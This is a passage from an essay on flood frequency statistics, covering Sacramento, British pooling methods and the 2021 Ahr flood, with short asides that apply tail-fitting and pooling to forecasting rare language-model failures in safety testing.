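Here V is the error variance of each estimate. Suppose a gauge with about 30 years of record has a skew of 0.6 with an error variance of 0.20, and studies of the region give a skew of zero with a variance of 0.10. The regional value is twice as precise, so it gets twice the weight:

G_weighted = (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0) / 0.30 = 0.2

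If the two errors are independent, the result has a variance of 0.067 and a standard error of 0.26, about what 90 years of record would give. On a river whose floods vary as much as the American's, lowering the skew from 0.6 to 0.2 lowers the hundred-year flood by 24%. A short record would otherwise produce a very high estimate if it included one freakish flood and a very low estimate if it didn't.

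The committee averaged the skews of seven rivers on the western slope of the Sierra Nevada. The skews ranged from −0.33 to 0.07, and their average was −0.1. But the same storms flood all seven rivers, so the errors in their skews were not independent. The average correlation between the rivers' annual floods was 0.89. A simulation showed that averaging the skews reduced the standard error only from 0.25 to 0.21. If the rivers had been independent, averaging would have reduced it to 0.09.

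The Corps had used the national map of skews in Bulletin 17B, where the values change steeply around Sacramento. It read the map at the centre of the river basin instead of at the gauge, which gave a regional skew of 0.1 instead of zero. After weighting and rounding, the Corps had a skew of zero, compared with the committee's −0.1. On the 93-year record, that difference alone raises the hundred-year flood estimate by 14,000 cubic feet per second.

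### How certain the estimate was

The National Research Council also dropped the expected-probability correction, the upward adjustment for short records that the Corps had applied. It then used the Expected Moments Algorithm to add evidence from before 1905, including a great flood in 1862, which it estimated at 147,000. The algorithm can include years when nobody measured the river but the flood is known to have stayed below some level. It fills in those years with values the current curve implies, recalculates the mean, standard deviation and skew, and repeats until they converge. Bulletin 17C later made this algorithm the federal standard.

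The committee's fits show how each of these choices moved the hundred-year flood.

| Estimate | Hundred-year flood |
|---|---|
| Corps, 1998 | 215,000 |
| Without the expected-probability correction | 204,500 |
| With a skew of −0.1 instead of zero | 190,500 |
| With the evidence from 1848 to 1904 | 185,000 |

The committee accepted the Corps' measurements for 1905 to 1997. The entire difference of 30,000 came from choices about method and which other evidence to include.

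That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The committee calculated 90% confidence limits by going 1.645 standard errors above and below the logarithm of the estimate. For the hundred-year flood, the standard error was about 0.089, so the limits are 0.146 either side of the logarithm, a factor of 1.4 in each direction. This gives limits of 131,000 and 257,000. For the thousand-year flood, the limits are 206,000 and 607,000.

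The committee points out that Bulletin 17B's confidence limits are too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty in the skew. Bulletin 17C's limits account for that uncertainty, but neither set allows for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape.

Sacramento's legal status nevertheless depended on a single number. The National Research Council wrote that if the lower estimate took parts of the city out of the hundred-year floodplain, it would be "by the thinnest of margins". The evidence for and against removing them was about equal, so the committee compared the consequences of the two possible mistakes. Wrongly keeping an area in the floodplain would impose building restrictions that might prove unnecessary, while removing it by mistake would delay flood protection, perhaps catastrophically. The committee urged the authorities to act on the risk without waiting for a better estimate.

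The figure of 185,000 dates from 1999. Anyone updating it now would have almost 30 more years of floods to include, along with a newer USGS analysis of regional skew for California and a higher estimate of the 1862 flood. In 2009, USGS hydrologist Charles Parrett recommended raising that flood's estimated peak from 265,000 to 318,000, according to *Peak Discharge Data for Estimating 1862 American River Flood*. At the committee's ratio of three-day flow to peak, that would raise its estimated three-day flow from 147,000 to about 175,000.

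### Adding one flood

We used the committee's statistics to isolate the effect of the 1986 flood. We removed the flood from the 93-year record, recalculated the mean, standard deviation and skew, and then put it back. For comparison, we added the same flood to an invented 30-year record with the same statistics as the longer one. All four fits use the record's own skew, with no regional skew.

| Record | Skew | Hundred-year flood | Return period of the 1986 flood |
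|---|---|---|---|
| 92 years, without 1986 | −0.11 | 178,000 | 81 years |
| 93 years, with 1986 | −0.06 | 196,000 | 63 years |
| 30 years, without 1986 | −0.11 | 178,000 | 81 years |
| 31 years, with 1986 | 0.01 | 234,000 | 42 years |

One flood raises the hundred-year estimate by 10% in the long record and by 32% in the short one. It increases the mean, the standard deviation and the skew, and all three increases raise the upper end of the curve. If a regional study had fixed the skew at −0.11, the estimate from the short record would have risen by 21%, about a third less than it did.

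Some of the public confusion after a great flood comes from the change shown in the last column. In the short record, the same flood has a return period of 81 years by the old curve and 42 by the new one. A levee built for the hundred-year flood on the old curve would now withstand only about the 50-year flood, even though the levee had not changed and the river might not have either.

### Luck, change or the wrong curve

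The simplest explanation of 1986 is bad luck. If floods of that size have a return period of 70 years, the chance of two or more in 93 years is 38%. If two occur at random times in that period, the chance that they fall within 11 years of each other is about 22%. Neither probability is unusually low, although the test is lenient because the 70-year estimate comes from a curve fitted to data that include both floods.

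The rest of the record is harder to explain by chance. The National Research Council found that the five largest floods since 1905 all came after 1950, as did ten of the thirteen largest. If every year had the same flood risk, independent of other years, the chance that the top five would all fall in the last 47 of the 93 years would be about 3% (our calculation). This figure somewhat overstates the evidence against chance, because people chose 1950 as the dividing line after seeing the data.

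A USGS hydrologist suggested that Folsom Dam had led the Corps to overestimate the later floods, because after 1956 the Corps had to reconstruct the natural flow by adding back the water that the reservoirs had held. The committee calculated that an error of one foot in the level of the full reservoir would have changed the 1986 figure by only 1.2%. It also found that six neighbouring rivers, with dams built at different times, had the same concentration of large floods after 1950, and that rainfall records showed the same pattern. The committee concluded that the increase in large floods was real.

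When the National Research Council estimated the hundred-year flood from successive 51-year periods, the estimate rose almost continuously through the record. The rise came mainly from greater variation between years, and only slightly from a change in the average flood. The committee could not tell how much of the increase was natural fluctuation and how much was due to human influence on the climate, or whether it would last. If it did last, a fit to all 93 years would underestimate the danger, because nearly half of those years came from a period when large floods were less likely. But a fit to the later years alone would use only half the data, and its estimate would be too high if the wet period ended.

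The committee also had evidence that the curve itself was wrong. Engineers had twice calculated the river's probable maximum flood, the largest that the worst reasonably possible storm could produce, at 401,000 and 485,000. The committee thought a flood that extreme should have a return period of at least 1,000 years. Its own curve narrowly met this standard, with return periods of 1,500 and 3,400 years, but the Corps' curve gave only 800 years for the lower figure.

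The National Research Council ran a stronger test by comparing the estimated frequency curves for three-day river flow and three-day rainfall over the basin. The two curves crossed, which implied that in events rarer than those at the crossing, more water would run off the basin than fell on it. The rainfall curve could have been wrong, but the committee thought it more likely that the true flood curve flattens at high flows, and traces of ancient floods supported this. A rough model of how rainfall becomes runoff matched the measured floods well and gave lower flows than the log-Pearson curve for floods rarer than about the hundred-year flood.

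The committee therefore recommended using its curve only up to the 200-year flood, an extrapolation ratio of about 2 for the 93-year record. It stopped there because of physical evidence from the basin, though the limit also happens to match the old rule of thumb.

The wrong curve does not explain the 1986 flood. The evidence against the curve suggests that it overestimates floods larger than any measured, whereas Sacramento's problem was that large floods had come too often. The remaining explanations are luck and change, and 93 years of data are not enough to tell which is right. The choice affects the estimate because a hydrologist who attributes the floods to luck should use the whole record, while one who attributes them to lasting change should give more weight to recent decades. The committee thought Sacramento faced a severe flood risk in either case.

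### One more bad prompt

A forecast of rare model failures has the same weakness if it rests on the few worst prompts in a test, and the longer extrapolation makes the weakness worse. To use our own example, suppose a developer scores 3,000 responses for severity and fits an exponential tail (ξ = 0) to the 30 that pass a high threshold. If those 30 exceed the threshold by one unit on average, then under the fitted tail one response in a billion will exceed it by more than 16.1 units.

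The developer then runs one more prompt, and its response scores six units above the threshold. This is unusual but plausible, since about one in 14 batches of 30 exceedances would contain a score that high. The average excess rises from 1 to 1.16, and the one-in-a-billion level rises from 16.1 to 18.8. The developer now expects responses to pass the old level about once in 100 million queries, ten times as often as first forecast. At a billion queries a day, the forecast rises from one failure a day to ten. The calculation assumes that the developer knows the shape of the tail. Estimating ξ from the same 31 scores would move the forecast further, just as estimating the skew from a short record does for floods.

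Readers would have been better prepared for the revision if the first forecast had included an interval. With 30 exceedances, the average excess has a standard error of about 18%, so an approximate 90% interval for the one-in-a-billion level runs from 11 to 21 units above the threshold. The revised figure of 18.8 is well inside that range. Without the interval, readers could mistake the revision for a discovery that the model is ten times as dangerous. A developer whose failure score falls within the interval, like Sacramento, has to decide whether overestimating or underestimating the risk would be worse.

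The developer also needs to decide in advance when to revise the forecast. The Corps published its new curve after two great floods prompted it to look again. If forecasters refit only after something bad happens, their estimates will be too high on average, because they never refit after a long quiet stretch, when the estimate would fall. Refitting after every 10,000 new prompts, for example, would count the harmless ones too. The developer can still act at once on an alarming response found between refits, but should wait for the full batch before updating the forecast.

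The rule should also separate new data from new methods. The National Research Council expects both to change flood curves, but warns that revisions from new methods are much harder to handle politically. Changing the grader or the threshold can change a forecast as much as a new failure would. Recalculating the old forecast with the new method, before adding any new prompts, would show how much of the change came from the model's behaviour.

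## Britain: pooling records from similar rivers

British hydrologists take most of the flood curve from similar rivers, whereas the Sacramento committee took only the skew from neighbouring ones. They combine the records of 15 to 20 gauges, and often use little from the river itself except the size of an ordinary flood. The idea, described in *Quantifying uncertainty components in flood frequency estimation* (Salinas Illarena, 2015), is that a flood nobody has yet measured on one river may already have happened on another.

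### Scale and growth

Floods on a large river and a small one differ too much in size for a hydrologist to combine the raw records. Dalrymple's USGS manual of 1960 dealt with this by the index-flood method. The hydrologist divides every flood in a record by that river's typical flood, the index flood. What remains is a list of ratios such as 0.8 or 2.5. If the rivers are alike in everything except scale, the ratios all come from one distribution, and a single curve fits them. Hydrologists call it the growth curve. To estimate a flood on a particular river, they multiply back:

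Q_T = index flood × z_T

Here z_T, the growth factor, is the number of times larger the T-year flood is than the index flood.

A few years of data give a fair estimate of the index flood, because floods of that size are common. Where there is no gauge, British hydrologists estimate it with a formula that uses the area, rainfall, soil and lakes of the catchment (the land that drains to the site). *The FEH 2025 statistical method update* (Vesuviano and Griffin, 2025) reports that the formula explains 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the index flood across 626 rural gauges, but its typical error is a factor of 1.43. Adjusting the estimate using the formula's errors at the eight nearest gauges reduces this to a factor of 1.37.

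The *Flood Studies Report* of 1975 divided the British Isles into eleven regions and gave each one a growth curve. Kjeldsen, Jones and Bayliss (2008), in *Improving the FEH statistical procedures for flood frequency estimation*, recall complaints that the regions mixed catchments of very different size and soil, and that similar sites on either side of a boundary could get different curves. In 1999 the Flood Estimation Handbook, whose statistical volume is Robson and Reed's *Statistical procedures for flood frequency estimation*, replaced the fixed regions with a separate pooling group for each site, made up of gauges on similar catchments anywhere in the country. The handbook also replaced the mean annual flood with the median as its index, because one enormous flood in a short record hardly changes the median.

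The 2008 revision kept this framework but used longer records and new measures of similarity between rivers. Kjeldsen and colleagues compared the two versions by treating gauged rivers as if they had no gauge. The new estimates of the hundred-year flood ranged from 0.48 to 2.24 times the old ones, and half of them were more than 14% higher. According to the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, procedures released in autumn 2025 have replaced most of the 1999 and 2008 statistical methods for sites without gauges.

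### L-moments and a small example

The handbook summarizes each record with L-moments, statistics that *Regional Frequency Analysis* (Hosking and Wallis, 1997) popularized among hydrologists. L-moments use only differences between ranked floods, so a single extreme flood has less weight than in the ordinary skew.

The first L-moment, l₁, is the mean. For the second, draw two years at random and subtract the smaller flood from the larger. Half the average difference is l₂. For the third, draw three years, and subtract the gap between the middle and smallest floods from the gap between the largest and middle ones. A third of the average result is l₃. Two ratios then describe the record whatever the size of the river:

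L-CV: t₂ = l₂/l₁

L-skewness: t₃ = l₃/l₂

The L-CV measures how much floods vary from year to year, and the L-skewness measures how far the large floods extend beyond the others. *FEH statistical method*, an earlier version of the 2025 update from the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology, gives typical British values of 0.2075 for the L-CV and 0.1834 for the L-skewness. An L-CV of 0.2075 means that the floods in two randomly chosen years differ on average by about 40% of the mean flood.

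British practice turns the two ratios into a growth curve with the generalized logistic distribution. For this distribution the shape parameter ξ is simply the L-skewness, and with the median as the index flood,

z_T = 1 + (β/ξ)[(T − 1)^ξ − 1]

β = t₂ ξ sin(πξ) / [πξ(ξ − t₂) + t₂ sin(πξ)]

This example uses five invented rivers. A town on River A wants to know the size of its hundred-year flood but has only 20 years of records, which include one exceptional flood.

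| River | Years of record | Median flood (m³/s) | L-CV | L-skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| B | 50 | 120 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| C | 45 | 65 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| D | 60 | 210 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| E | 25 | 90 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Weighting each river by its years of record gives an average L-CV of 0.21 and an average L-skewness of 0.18. The growth factor for the hundred-year flood is then 2.52, and multiplying by River A's median of 40 gives 101 cubic metres per second. River A's own ratios give 145. (The British procedure also weights rivers by likeness, and treats a site that has its own gauge separately.)

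Which estimate is better depends on why River A had its exceptional flood. If it was bad luck, the other four rivers' records correct for it, and 145 is nearly a 700-year flood. If River A has a heavier tail than the others, floods would overtop a levee built for 101 about once every 30 years.

### Choosing the rivers

The 2025 method compares catchments by five properties: area, annual rainfall, the damping effect of lakes and reservoirs, the share of land that is floodplain, and how readily the soil and rock absorb water. To calculate the distance between two catchments, the hydrologist divides the difference in each property by that property's typical spread, squares the result and multiplies it by a weight, then adds up the five values and takes the square root. The gauges with the smallest distances join the group. The 2008 version gave area more than six times the weight of rainfall,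 and UKCEH found that area overwhelmed the other properties. Area and rainfall now have nearly equal weights.

UKCEH chose the five properties by how well they predicted the L-moments at each gauge. Together they explained 47% of the variation in L-CV, but the best formula for L-skewness explained less than 4%. A hydrologist can therefore identify rivers whose floods vary by similar amounts from year to year, but can barely tell from the landscape which rivers have heavy tails.

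That would matter little if all rivers had nearly the same tail and the measured differences were mostly noise. Some of the variation is certainly noise, since a few decades of floods give a poor estimate of L-skewness. But Salinas Illarena tested whether the generalized extreme value distribution could describe floods in 4,105 European catchments, and rejected it as a single model for the continent because its simulated records varied less in shape than the real ones.

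Hosking and Wallis devised a test for whether a group is too mixed. The hydrologist calculates V, the spread of the L-CVs between the gauges, with more weight on longer records. A computer then invents hundreds of groups whose rivers are identical apart from scale, with the same record lengths as the real gauges, and finds V for each. If μ is the mean of the simulated values and σ their standard deviation, then

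H = (V − μ)/σ

Hosking and Wallis consider a group acceptably uniform if H is below 1, possibly mixed from 1 to 2, and definitely mixed at 2 or above. The British version includes the spread in L-skewness and is more lenient, treating a group as strongly mixed only above 4. When the records are short, a low score is only weak evidence that a group is uniform, because chance alone produces a wide spread that can hide real differences.

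A mixed group can still be worth using. Suppose a river's own record gives the hundred-year growth factor with a typical error of 30%, and a pooled estimate has a chance error of 15%. If the river's true growth factor differs from the group's by 10%, the pooled estimate has a combined error of √(15² + 10²), or 18%. Pooling is worse only when the difference exceeds 26%. Longer records reduce the chance error of both estimates but not the difference between the river and its group, so they make pooling less advantageous.

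*Integrating historical archives and geospatial data to revise flood estimation equations* (Hoey, Tolentino and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly short records from 466 gauges in the Philippines. Formulas fitted to each region did not predict floods significantly better than one formula for the whole country, even though the climate differs between regions. With so little data per river, pooling a large and somewhat mixed group of rivers did little harm to the predictions.

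### From five times the return period to 800 station-years

The 1999 handbook's rule of thumb was that a pooling group should hold five times as many station-years as there are years in the target return period, so 500 for the hundred-year flood. If the rivers were alike and their floods independent, 500 station-years would contain, on average, five floods of at least the hundred-year size, and the hydrologist would hardly need to extrapolate.

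The rule requires larger groups for rarer floods, and larger groups are harder to fill with similar rivers. Across 696 British gauges, groups built this way for the 50-year flood had 11 members on average, and 34% of the groups scored above 2 on the British version of the test. For the hundred-year flood, the average group had 22 members and 52% scored above 2. A thousand-year flood would require 5,000 station-years, or about 110 gauges at today's average record length, but fewer than 400 rural gauges in the country are suitable for pooling. The rule also produced a different group for each return period, so estimates of the 50-year and 200-year floods at one site came from different growth curves.

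The 2008 revision set the size of a pooling group at 500 station-years for every return period. Kjeldsen and colleagues chose this size by measuring how well groups of different sizes reproduced the growth curves of individual gauges. UKCEH repeated the test for the 2025 method, using 378 gauges and 20 target sizes from 100 to 2,000 station-years, and found the smallest error at 800. A typical group grew only from about 15 gauges to about 18, because the average rural record lengthened from 33 to 45 years between the two studies.

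These studies measure error as the typical gap between the logarithms of the pooled growth factor and the gauge's own. For the hundred-year flood, the error fell from 0.260 with the 2008 method to 0.248 with the new one, which means the pooled factor typically differs from the gauge's own by about 28%. The difference is about 19% for the 30-year flood and 52% for the thousand-year flood. Some of it comes from error in the gauge's own growth factor, which is extrapolated from a few decades of data.

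### One storm, many gauges

The Sacramento committee gained little from averaging seven rivers because the same storms flood them all. Pooled records from a dozen rivers in northern England can likewise amount to a dozen measurements of one winter storm. Hosking and Wallis therefore warn against treating N gauges with n years of data each as a single record of N × n years.

The loss can be calculated. If every pair of gauges has correlation ρ in the statistic that the hydrologist is averaging, N gauges are worth only

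N_e = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. UKCEH measured how the correlations of L-CV and L-skewness between British gauges fall with the distance between their catchments. We put its formulas into the equation for a group of 16 gauges that share the same 50 years, nominally 800 station-years, and treated all pairs as equally far apart.

| Distance between catchments | Effective station-years for L-CV | Effective station-years for L-skewness |
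|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 105 | 155 |
| 50 km | 185 | 335 |
| 100 km | 270 | 490 |
| 200 km | 415 | 670 |

Records from sixteen rivers in one small district give about as much information about variability as records from two independent rivers, while sixteen rivers scattered over the country give about as much as eight. Choosing gauges from similar catchments instead of nearby ones therefore has a second benefit, because similar catchments may be hundreds of kilometres apart and flood in different storms.

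In northern Germany, *Flood Frequency Hydrology with Limited Data for the Weser River Basin, Germany* (2019) screened 19 gauges for redundancy and for records disturbed by reservoirs, then pooled 840 years of data. Individual records covered 52 to 94 years. The pooled estimates differed from single-gauge ones by up to 71% for the hundred-year flood and 107% for the five-hundred-year flood. The choice of method can therefore change the estimate greatly, but these differences don't show which estimate was more accurate.

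### Testing the pool

Hosking and Wallis prefer to test pooling on simulated rivers, because the true hundred-year flood is then known. They varied the record length from 10 to 100 years. In some regions they mixed dissimilar rivers, in some they made floods at different gauges correlated, and in some they fitted a curve from the wrong family. They concluded that pooling is still more accurate than single-gauge estimates when these faults are moderate, and that enlarging a group beyond about 20 gauges adds little accuracy.

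In *Megafloods in Europe can be anticipated from observations in hydrologically similar catchments*, Bertola, Blöschl and colleagues (2023) tested pooling on real disasters. They collected annual floods from 8,023 European gauges and identified 510 floods since 2000 that were unexpected from local data. Each set a record at its gauge and was an extreme outlier, with a return period at least three times that of the next largest flood. For each one, they looked for catchments in the same broad climatic region that were similar in area and in the mean and variability of ordinary floods. They used only measurements made before the year of the disaster.

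Bertola and colleagues drew an envelope instead of fitting a growth curve. An envelope is a line relating flood size to catchment area that lies above every flood in the group. In 95.5% of the catchments, the later disaster stayed below the line, so a flood that surprised people on one river had usually been matched elsewhere in Europe.

The success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because a high enough envelope would always pass the test. Only about one flood in ten was between 75% and 150% of its envelope, and most of the others were well below it. Adding catchments to a group can raise the envelope but never lower it, and when Bertola and colleagues included less similar catchments, more of the disasters fell below it. An envelope also has no return period. Bertola and colleagues describe it as a possible worst case, suited to emergency planning and to checking very large dams,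 but too high for designing most flood defences.

One example is the River Derwent in Cumbria, in north-west England. Its flood of November 2009 was 58% larger than the previous record, set only in 2005, and a flood in 2015 exceeded the 2009 peak by 11%. The envelope, drawn from floods before 2009 in 196 similar catchments, was almost twice as high as the 2009 flood. It included much larger extremes than the Derwent's from Norwegian rivers, which a British pooling group would have left out.

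An ordinary pooled estimate, using a growth curve with typical British ratios, fits this sequence poorly. If the 2005 flood was a 30-year flood, we calculate that the 2009 flood would have a return period of about 310 years and the 2015 flood about 530 years. The chance of a flood as large as the 2015 one within six years of 2009 would be about 1%. But Britain's flood dataset includes around 900 gauges, and if they were independent, luck alone would produce two floods this rare within six years at one of them about once in 30 years. The Derwent floods may have been such a coincidence, or the river's flood distribution may have a heavier tail than the typical curve allows.

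For a town on such a river, evidence of its own past floods is more useful than data from another distant gauge. Dixon, Faulkner and colleagues (2017), in *Making better use of local data in flood frequency estimation*, recommend that practitioners in Britain routinely add evidence from old flood marks, deposits and channel widths to the handbook's methods.

### Pooling model failures

Hosking and Wallis note that their principles apply to any set of similar samples, such as industrial measurements of similar products. We extend them here to language models. A developer might test a model for 20 related behaviours, such as giving instructions for 20 kinds of weapon, with 3,000 prompts for each. The median score for each behaviour would be its index flood, and the scaled scores from all 20 would share one growth curve.

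Pooling brings the total to 60,000 prompts. By the five-times rule, that would be enough to estimate the failure expected once in 12,000 queries. For a failure that occurs once in a billion queries, the extrapolation ratio falls from about 330,000 to about 17,000, which is still far larger than any ratio in hydrology.

Pooling helps more with estimating the shape parameter, ξ. In the Sacramento section's example, 30 scores exceeded a high threshold by one unit on average, and an exponential tail put the one-in-a-billion level 16.1 units above the threshold. Estimating ξ from those 30 scores alone gives a standard error of about 0.18. Moving ξ by one standard error in either direction, with the scale fixed, puts the level anywhere from 5 to 98 units above the threshold. Pooling 30 exceedances from each of 20 behaviours reduces the standard error to 0.04 and narrows the range to 12 to 23 units.

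These figures assume that all 20 behaviours have the same tail. Suppose 19 have a ξ of zero, but the one that worries the developer has a ξ of 0.1. Its responses would pass the 16.1 level about once in 1.5 million queries instead of once in a billion. The developer couldn't detect the difference in ξ from that behaviour's 30 exceedances alone, because it is only about half the standard error of the estimate. British hydrologists have the same problem with L-skewness, but a small difference in shape causes them much less error because they extrapolate by a factor of ten at most, while the developer extrapolates by a factor of thousands.

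The scores must also be ones that can be scaled, which rules out a grader's marks because the steps between them may not be equal. Elicitation probabilities can be scaled, but they cannot exceed 1. A probability with a median of 0.01 can reach at most 100 times its median, while one with a median of one in a million can reach a million times its median. Behaviours with such different medians cannot share the upper end of a growth curve, so the developer would have to transform the probabilities first or pool only behaviours with similar medians.

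Vesuviano and Griffin mention that the 2008 team dropped part of some flood records that began before a reservoir was built and continued after it. New safety training can change a model as much as a dam changes a river, so results from the old version may reflect a tail that no longer exists. If the change was small, pooling results from both versions can help, but when both answered the same prompts, it helps less than doubling the number of independent prompts would. With a correlation of 0.8 between the versions' scores, two runs of 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 3,330 independent prompts.

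A model's responses to paraphrases of the same request are correlated, like readings from river gauges hit by the same storm. A model that refuses a request will probably also refuse it in slightly different words, and a jailbreak that works on one wording will probably work on many. Suppose a test consists of 30 requests with 100 paraphrases each, and scores for the same request have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for correlated gauges, applied within each request, the 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 59 independent ones. If none of them fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of roughly 5% on the failure rate, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent prompts. The same number of prompts divided into 300 requests with 10 paraphrases each would be equivalent to about 545 independent ones.

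## The Ahr valley in 2021: old floods left out of the record

The Ahr is an 86-kilometre river in western Germany that flows through a narrow, built-up valley into the Rhine. On 14 July 2021, 103 mm of rain fell over its catchment in 24 hours, according to *Hochwasser im Juli 2021*, a report for the state environment office by Berkler, Bettmann and colleagues (2022). That is one and a half times the normal total for all of July, and it fell on soil soaked by earlier rain. At Altenahr, where the gauge had never recorded a level above 3.7 metres, the river rose about seven metres in six hours. It destroyed the gauge, and the peak was estimated from flood marks at about ten metres. *Analyse der Hochwassergefährdung im Ahrtal unter Berücksichtigung historischer Hochwasser* (Vorogushyn, Apel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the flood killed 134 people in the valley and that two more were still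 missing in 2022.

Without a working gauge, hydrologists had to reconstruct the peak discharge, and their estimates differ widely. CEDIM's *Hochwasser Mitteleuropa, Juli 2021* (2021), an early report by a disaster research group, suggested about 500 cubic metres per second. Berkler and colleagues later estimated 750 to 1,000, and a reconstruction from flood marks gave 1,000 to 1,200. The marks are hard to interpret because debris clogged the bridges and water backed up behind them. At Altenahr, this backwater and the surges from collapsing bridges accounted for two or three metres of the ten-metre water level.

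Before the 2021 flood, the official hundred-year discharge at Altenahr was 241 cubic metres per second. The largest flood the gauge had measured, in June 2016, was 236, according to *Das Ahr Hochwasser im Juli 2021 die Wiederholung von 1804* (2023), an article in the local yearbook, Heimatjahrbuch Kreis Ahrweiler. *Wirkanalyse und Umsetzungsbewertung einzugsgebietsweiter Retentionspotenziale für die Ahr* (Stenger-Wolf, Sauter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the authorities have since raised the hundred-year figure to 500.

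### What the gauge had missed

The Ahr had flooded on this scale before. A flood in July 1804 killed 63 people, another devastated the valley in June 1910, and a house in the village of Dernau carries marks from both. In 2014, seven years before the disaster, the geographers Roggenkamp and Herget published discharges for five old floods, which they had reconstructed from flood marks and old cross-sections of the river. Vorogushyn and colleagues give these values for Altenahr:

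| Flood | Lowest estimate | Central estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1804 | 850 | 1,090 | 1,440 |
| June 1888 | 230 | 280 | 360 |
| June 1910 | 410 | 500 | 630 |
| January 1918 | 190 | 240 | 300 |
| January 1920 | 140 | 170 | 220 |

The state left the floods of 1804 and 1910 out of its hundred-year flood estimate because continuous measurements only start in 1946, according to *A multi-disciplinary analysis of the exceptional flood event of July 2021* (Ludwig, Ehmele and colleagues, 2023). This was ordinary practice. A German technical guideline recommended using historical floods, but the rules for hazard maps did not require it.

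The omission also affected the map of extreme floods, which emergency planners use to decide whom to evacuate. On the Ahr, the state set the extreme flood at 1.26 times the hundred-year flood, or about 300 cubic metres per second. The river had exceeded that discharge in 1804 and 1910. The map showed relatively little danger to built-up areas in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where 69 of the 134 people who died in the 2021 flood lived. When Vorogushyn and colleagues simulated a flood with the peak discharge of 1804, the flooded area came close to that of 2021. They expect updated maps to help residents and disaster managers prepare better for future extreme floods, but call it speculation whether such maps would have changed the outcome in 2021.

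### Refitting the curve

Vorogushyn and colleagues fitted the generalized extreme value distribution to the annual peaks at Altenahr, first using only the 74 measured years from 1946 to 2019 and then adding the five old floods. Neither fit includes the 2021 flood, which they assumed had the same peak as the 1804 flood.

| | Measured years only | With the five old floods (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape parameter ξ | 0.06 | 0.26 (about 0.1 to 0.4) |
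| Hundred-year flood | 227 | 315 (269 to 365) |
| Thousand-year flood | 322 | 609 (465 to 795) |
| Return period of the 2021 flood | over 100 million years | 8,663 years (2,645 to 58,731) |

The first curve fit the measured floods very well, so a hydrologist could not have known from the gauge record alone that the curve's tail was wrong.

The second curve still lies below the largest floods. Vorogushyn and colleagues filled the unmeasured years with ordinary floods drawn at random from the gauge record, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times with different values for the old discharges. The lengthened series therefore contains many small floods and only a few very large ones, and the small ones largely determine the fit. The floods of 1804 and 1910 both lie outside the curve's 90% interval. If floods like that of 1804 had a return period of 8,663 years, the chance of another within the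 next 217 years would have been 2.5% (our calculation).

Using the same family of curves and the same old floods, Berkler and colleagues provisionally estimated a return period of about 850 years for the 2021 flood. With separate curves for summer and winter floods, they estimated 450 to 550 years. Their fits include the 2021 flood, which shortens its estimated return period, as including the 1986 flood did at Sacramento.

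A rough check of the return period doesn't require fitting a curve to flood sizes. If floods as large as those of 1804 and 2021 occur at random and at a steady rate, the single 217-year gap between them gives a 90% interval for the return period of 72 to 4,200 years. That interval is too wide for setting the height of a levee, but it includes all the provisional figures from the state office and excludes both 8,663 years and 100 million years.

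### How an old flood enters the fit

A hydrologist can use the unmeasured years without inventing floods for them. Dixon and colleagues recommend maximum likelihood for combining old floods with gauged ones. Let G(x) again be the probability that a year's largest flood stays at or below x, and let g(x) be the corresponding density. The likelihood has three parts:

L = [g(x₁) × … × g(x_N)] × [g(z₁) × … × g(z_k)] × G(X₀)^(h − k)

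The first part covers the N measured years, with floods x₁ to x_N. The second covers k historical floods of known size, z₁ to z_k. The third covers the remaining years of an h-year historical period, when the hydrologist knows only that no flood passed a mark X₀. Statisticians call such observations censored. The mark should be high enough that people would have recorded any flood above it. On the River Wear at Durham, for example, Dixon and colleagues count six floods above the mark in 154 years, so the third part covers 148 years.

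The formula can also use less precise evidence. If a hydrologist knows only that an old flood was between a and b, G(b) − G(a) replaces g(z). For the 1804 flood on the Ahr, the term would be G(1,440) − G(850). If the hydrologist has only a report that the water passed the mark, the term is 1 − G(X₀). The Expected Moments Algorithm in the USGS guidelines handles the same kinds of data for the log-Pearson curve.

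The invented river from the first section can show what one old flood adds to an estimate. Its peaks pass 1,000 cubic metres per second once a year on average. In this example, 70 measured years contain 70 such peaks, and their sizes match an exponential tail with a scale of 200. Local chronicles cover the previous 200 years and record one flood of 3,000 and no other above 2,000. We fitted σ and ξ by maximum likelihood, using peaks over threshold for the measured years and keeping the rate at one peak a year.

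| Evidence used | ξ | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood | Return period of the 3,000 flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 measured years | 0 | 1,921 | 2,382 | 22,000 years |
| Plus the old flood, ignoring the 199 other years | 0.18 | 2,310 | 3,490 | 430 years |
| Plus the old flood and the 199 other years | 0.07 | 1,990 | 2,630 | 3,200 years |

The middle row shows the error from adding a famous flood to the record without the years around it. On that row's curve, floods pass 2,000 about every 45 years, so the chance of 199 years without a second one is about 1%. Including those years brings the curve back down. The old flood then raises the hundred-year estimate by only 4%, because the 70 measured floods fit an exponential tail so closely, but it makes the estimated chance of a flood of 3,000 about seven times as high.

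The chronicles also make the estimate more precise. By the usual large-sample formulas, they reduce the standard error of the hundred-year flood from 181 to 106, about as much as 130 more years of gauging would. For the ten-year flood, they add only as much precision as about 27 more years of gauging, because they contain little information about floods below the mark. Old flood marks therefore help a town planning a levee much more than one that wants to know how often a riverside road will flood. These figures assume an exponential tail and a complete list of floods above the mark.

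### Three objections to old floods

Estimates of old discharges are uncertain. The highest estimate for 1804 is 1.7 times the lowest. Roggenkamp and Herget reconstructed that flood at Dernau, about 10 km downstream of Altenahr, so Vorogushyn and colleagues scaled the discharge down by 10% for Altenahr. They also point out that the 1804 reconstruction doesn't account for clogged bridges, which could make the discharge look larger than it was. But even the lowest estimates for 1804 and 1910 are 3.5 and 1.7 times the old official hundred-year flood. Knowing a flood's exact size also makes little difference in our example. If the chronicles recorded only that one flood had passed 2,000, the standard error of the hundred-year flood would be 113 instead of 106.

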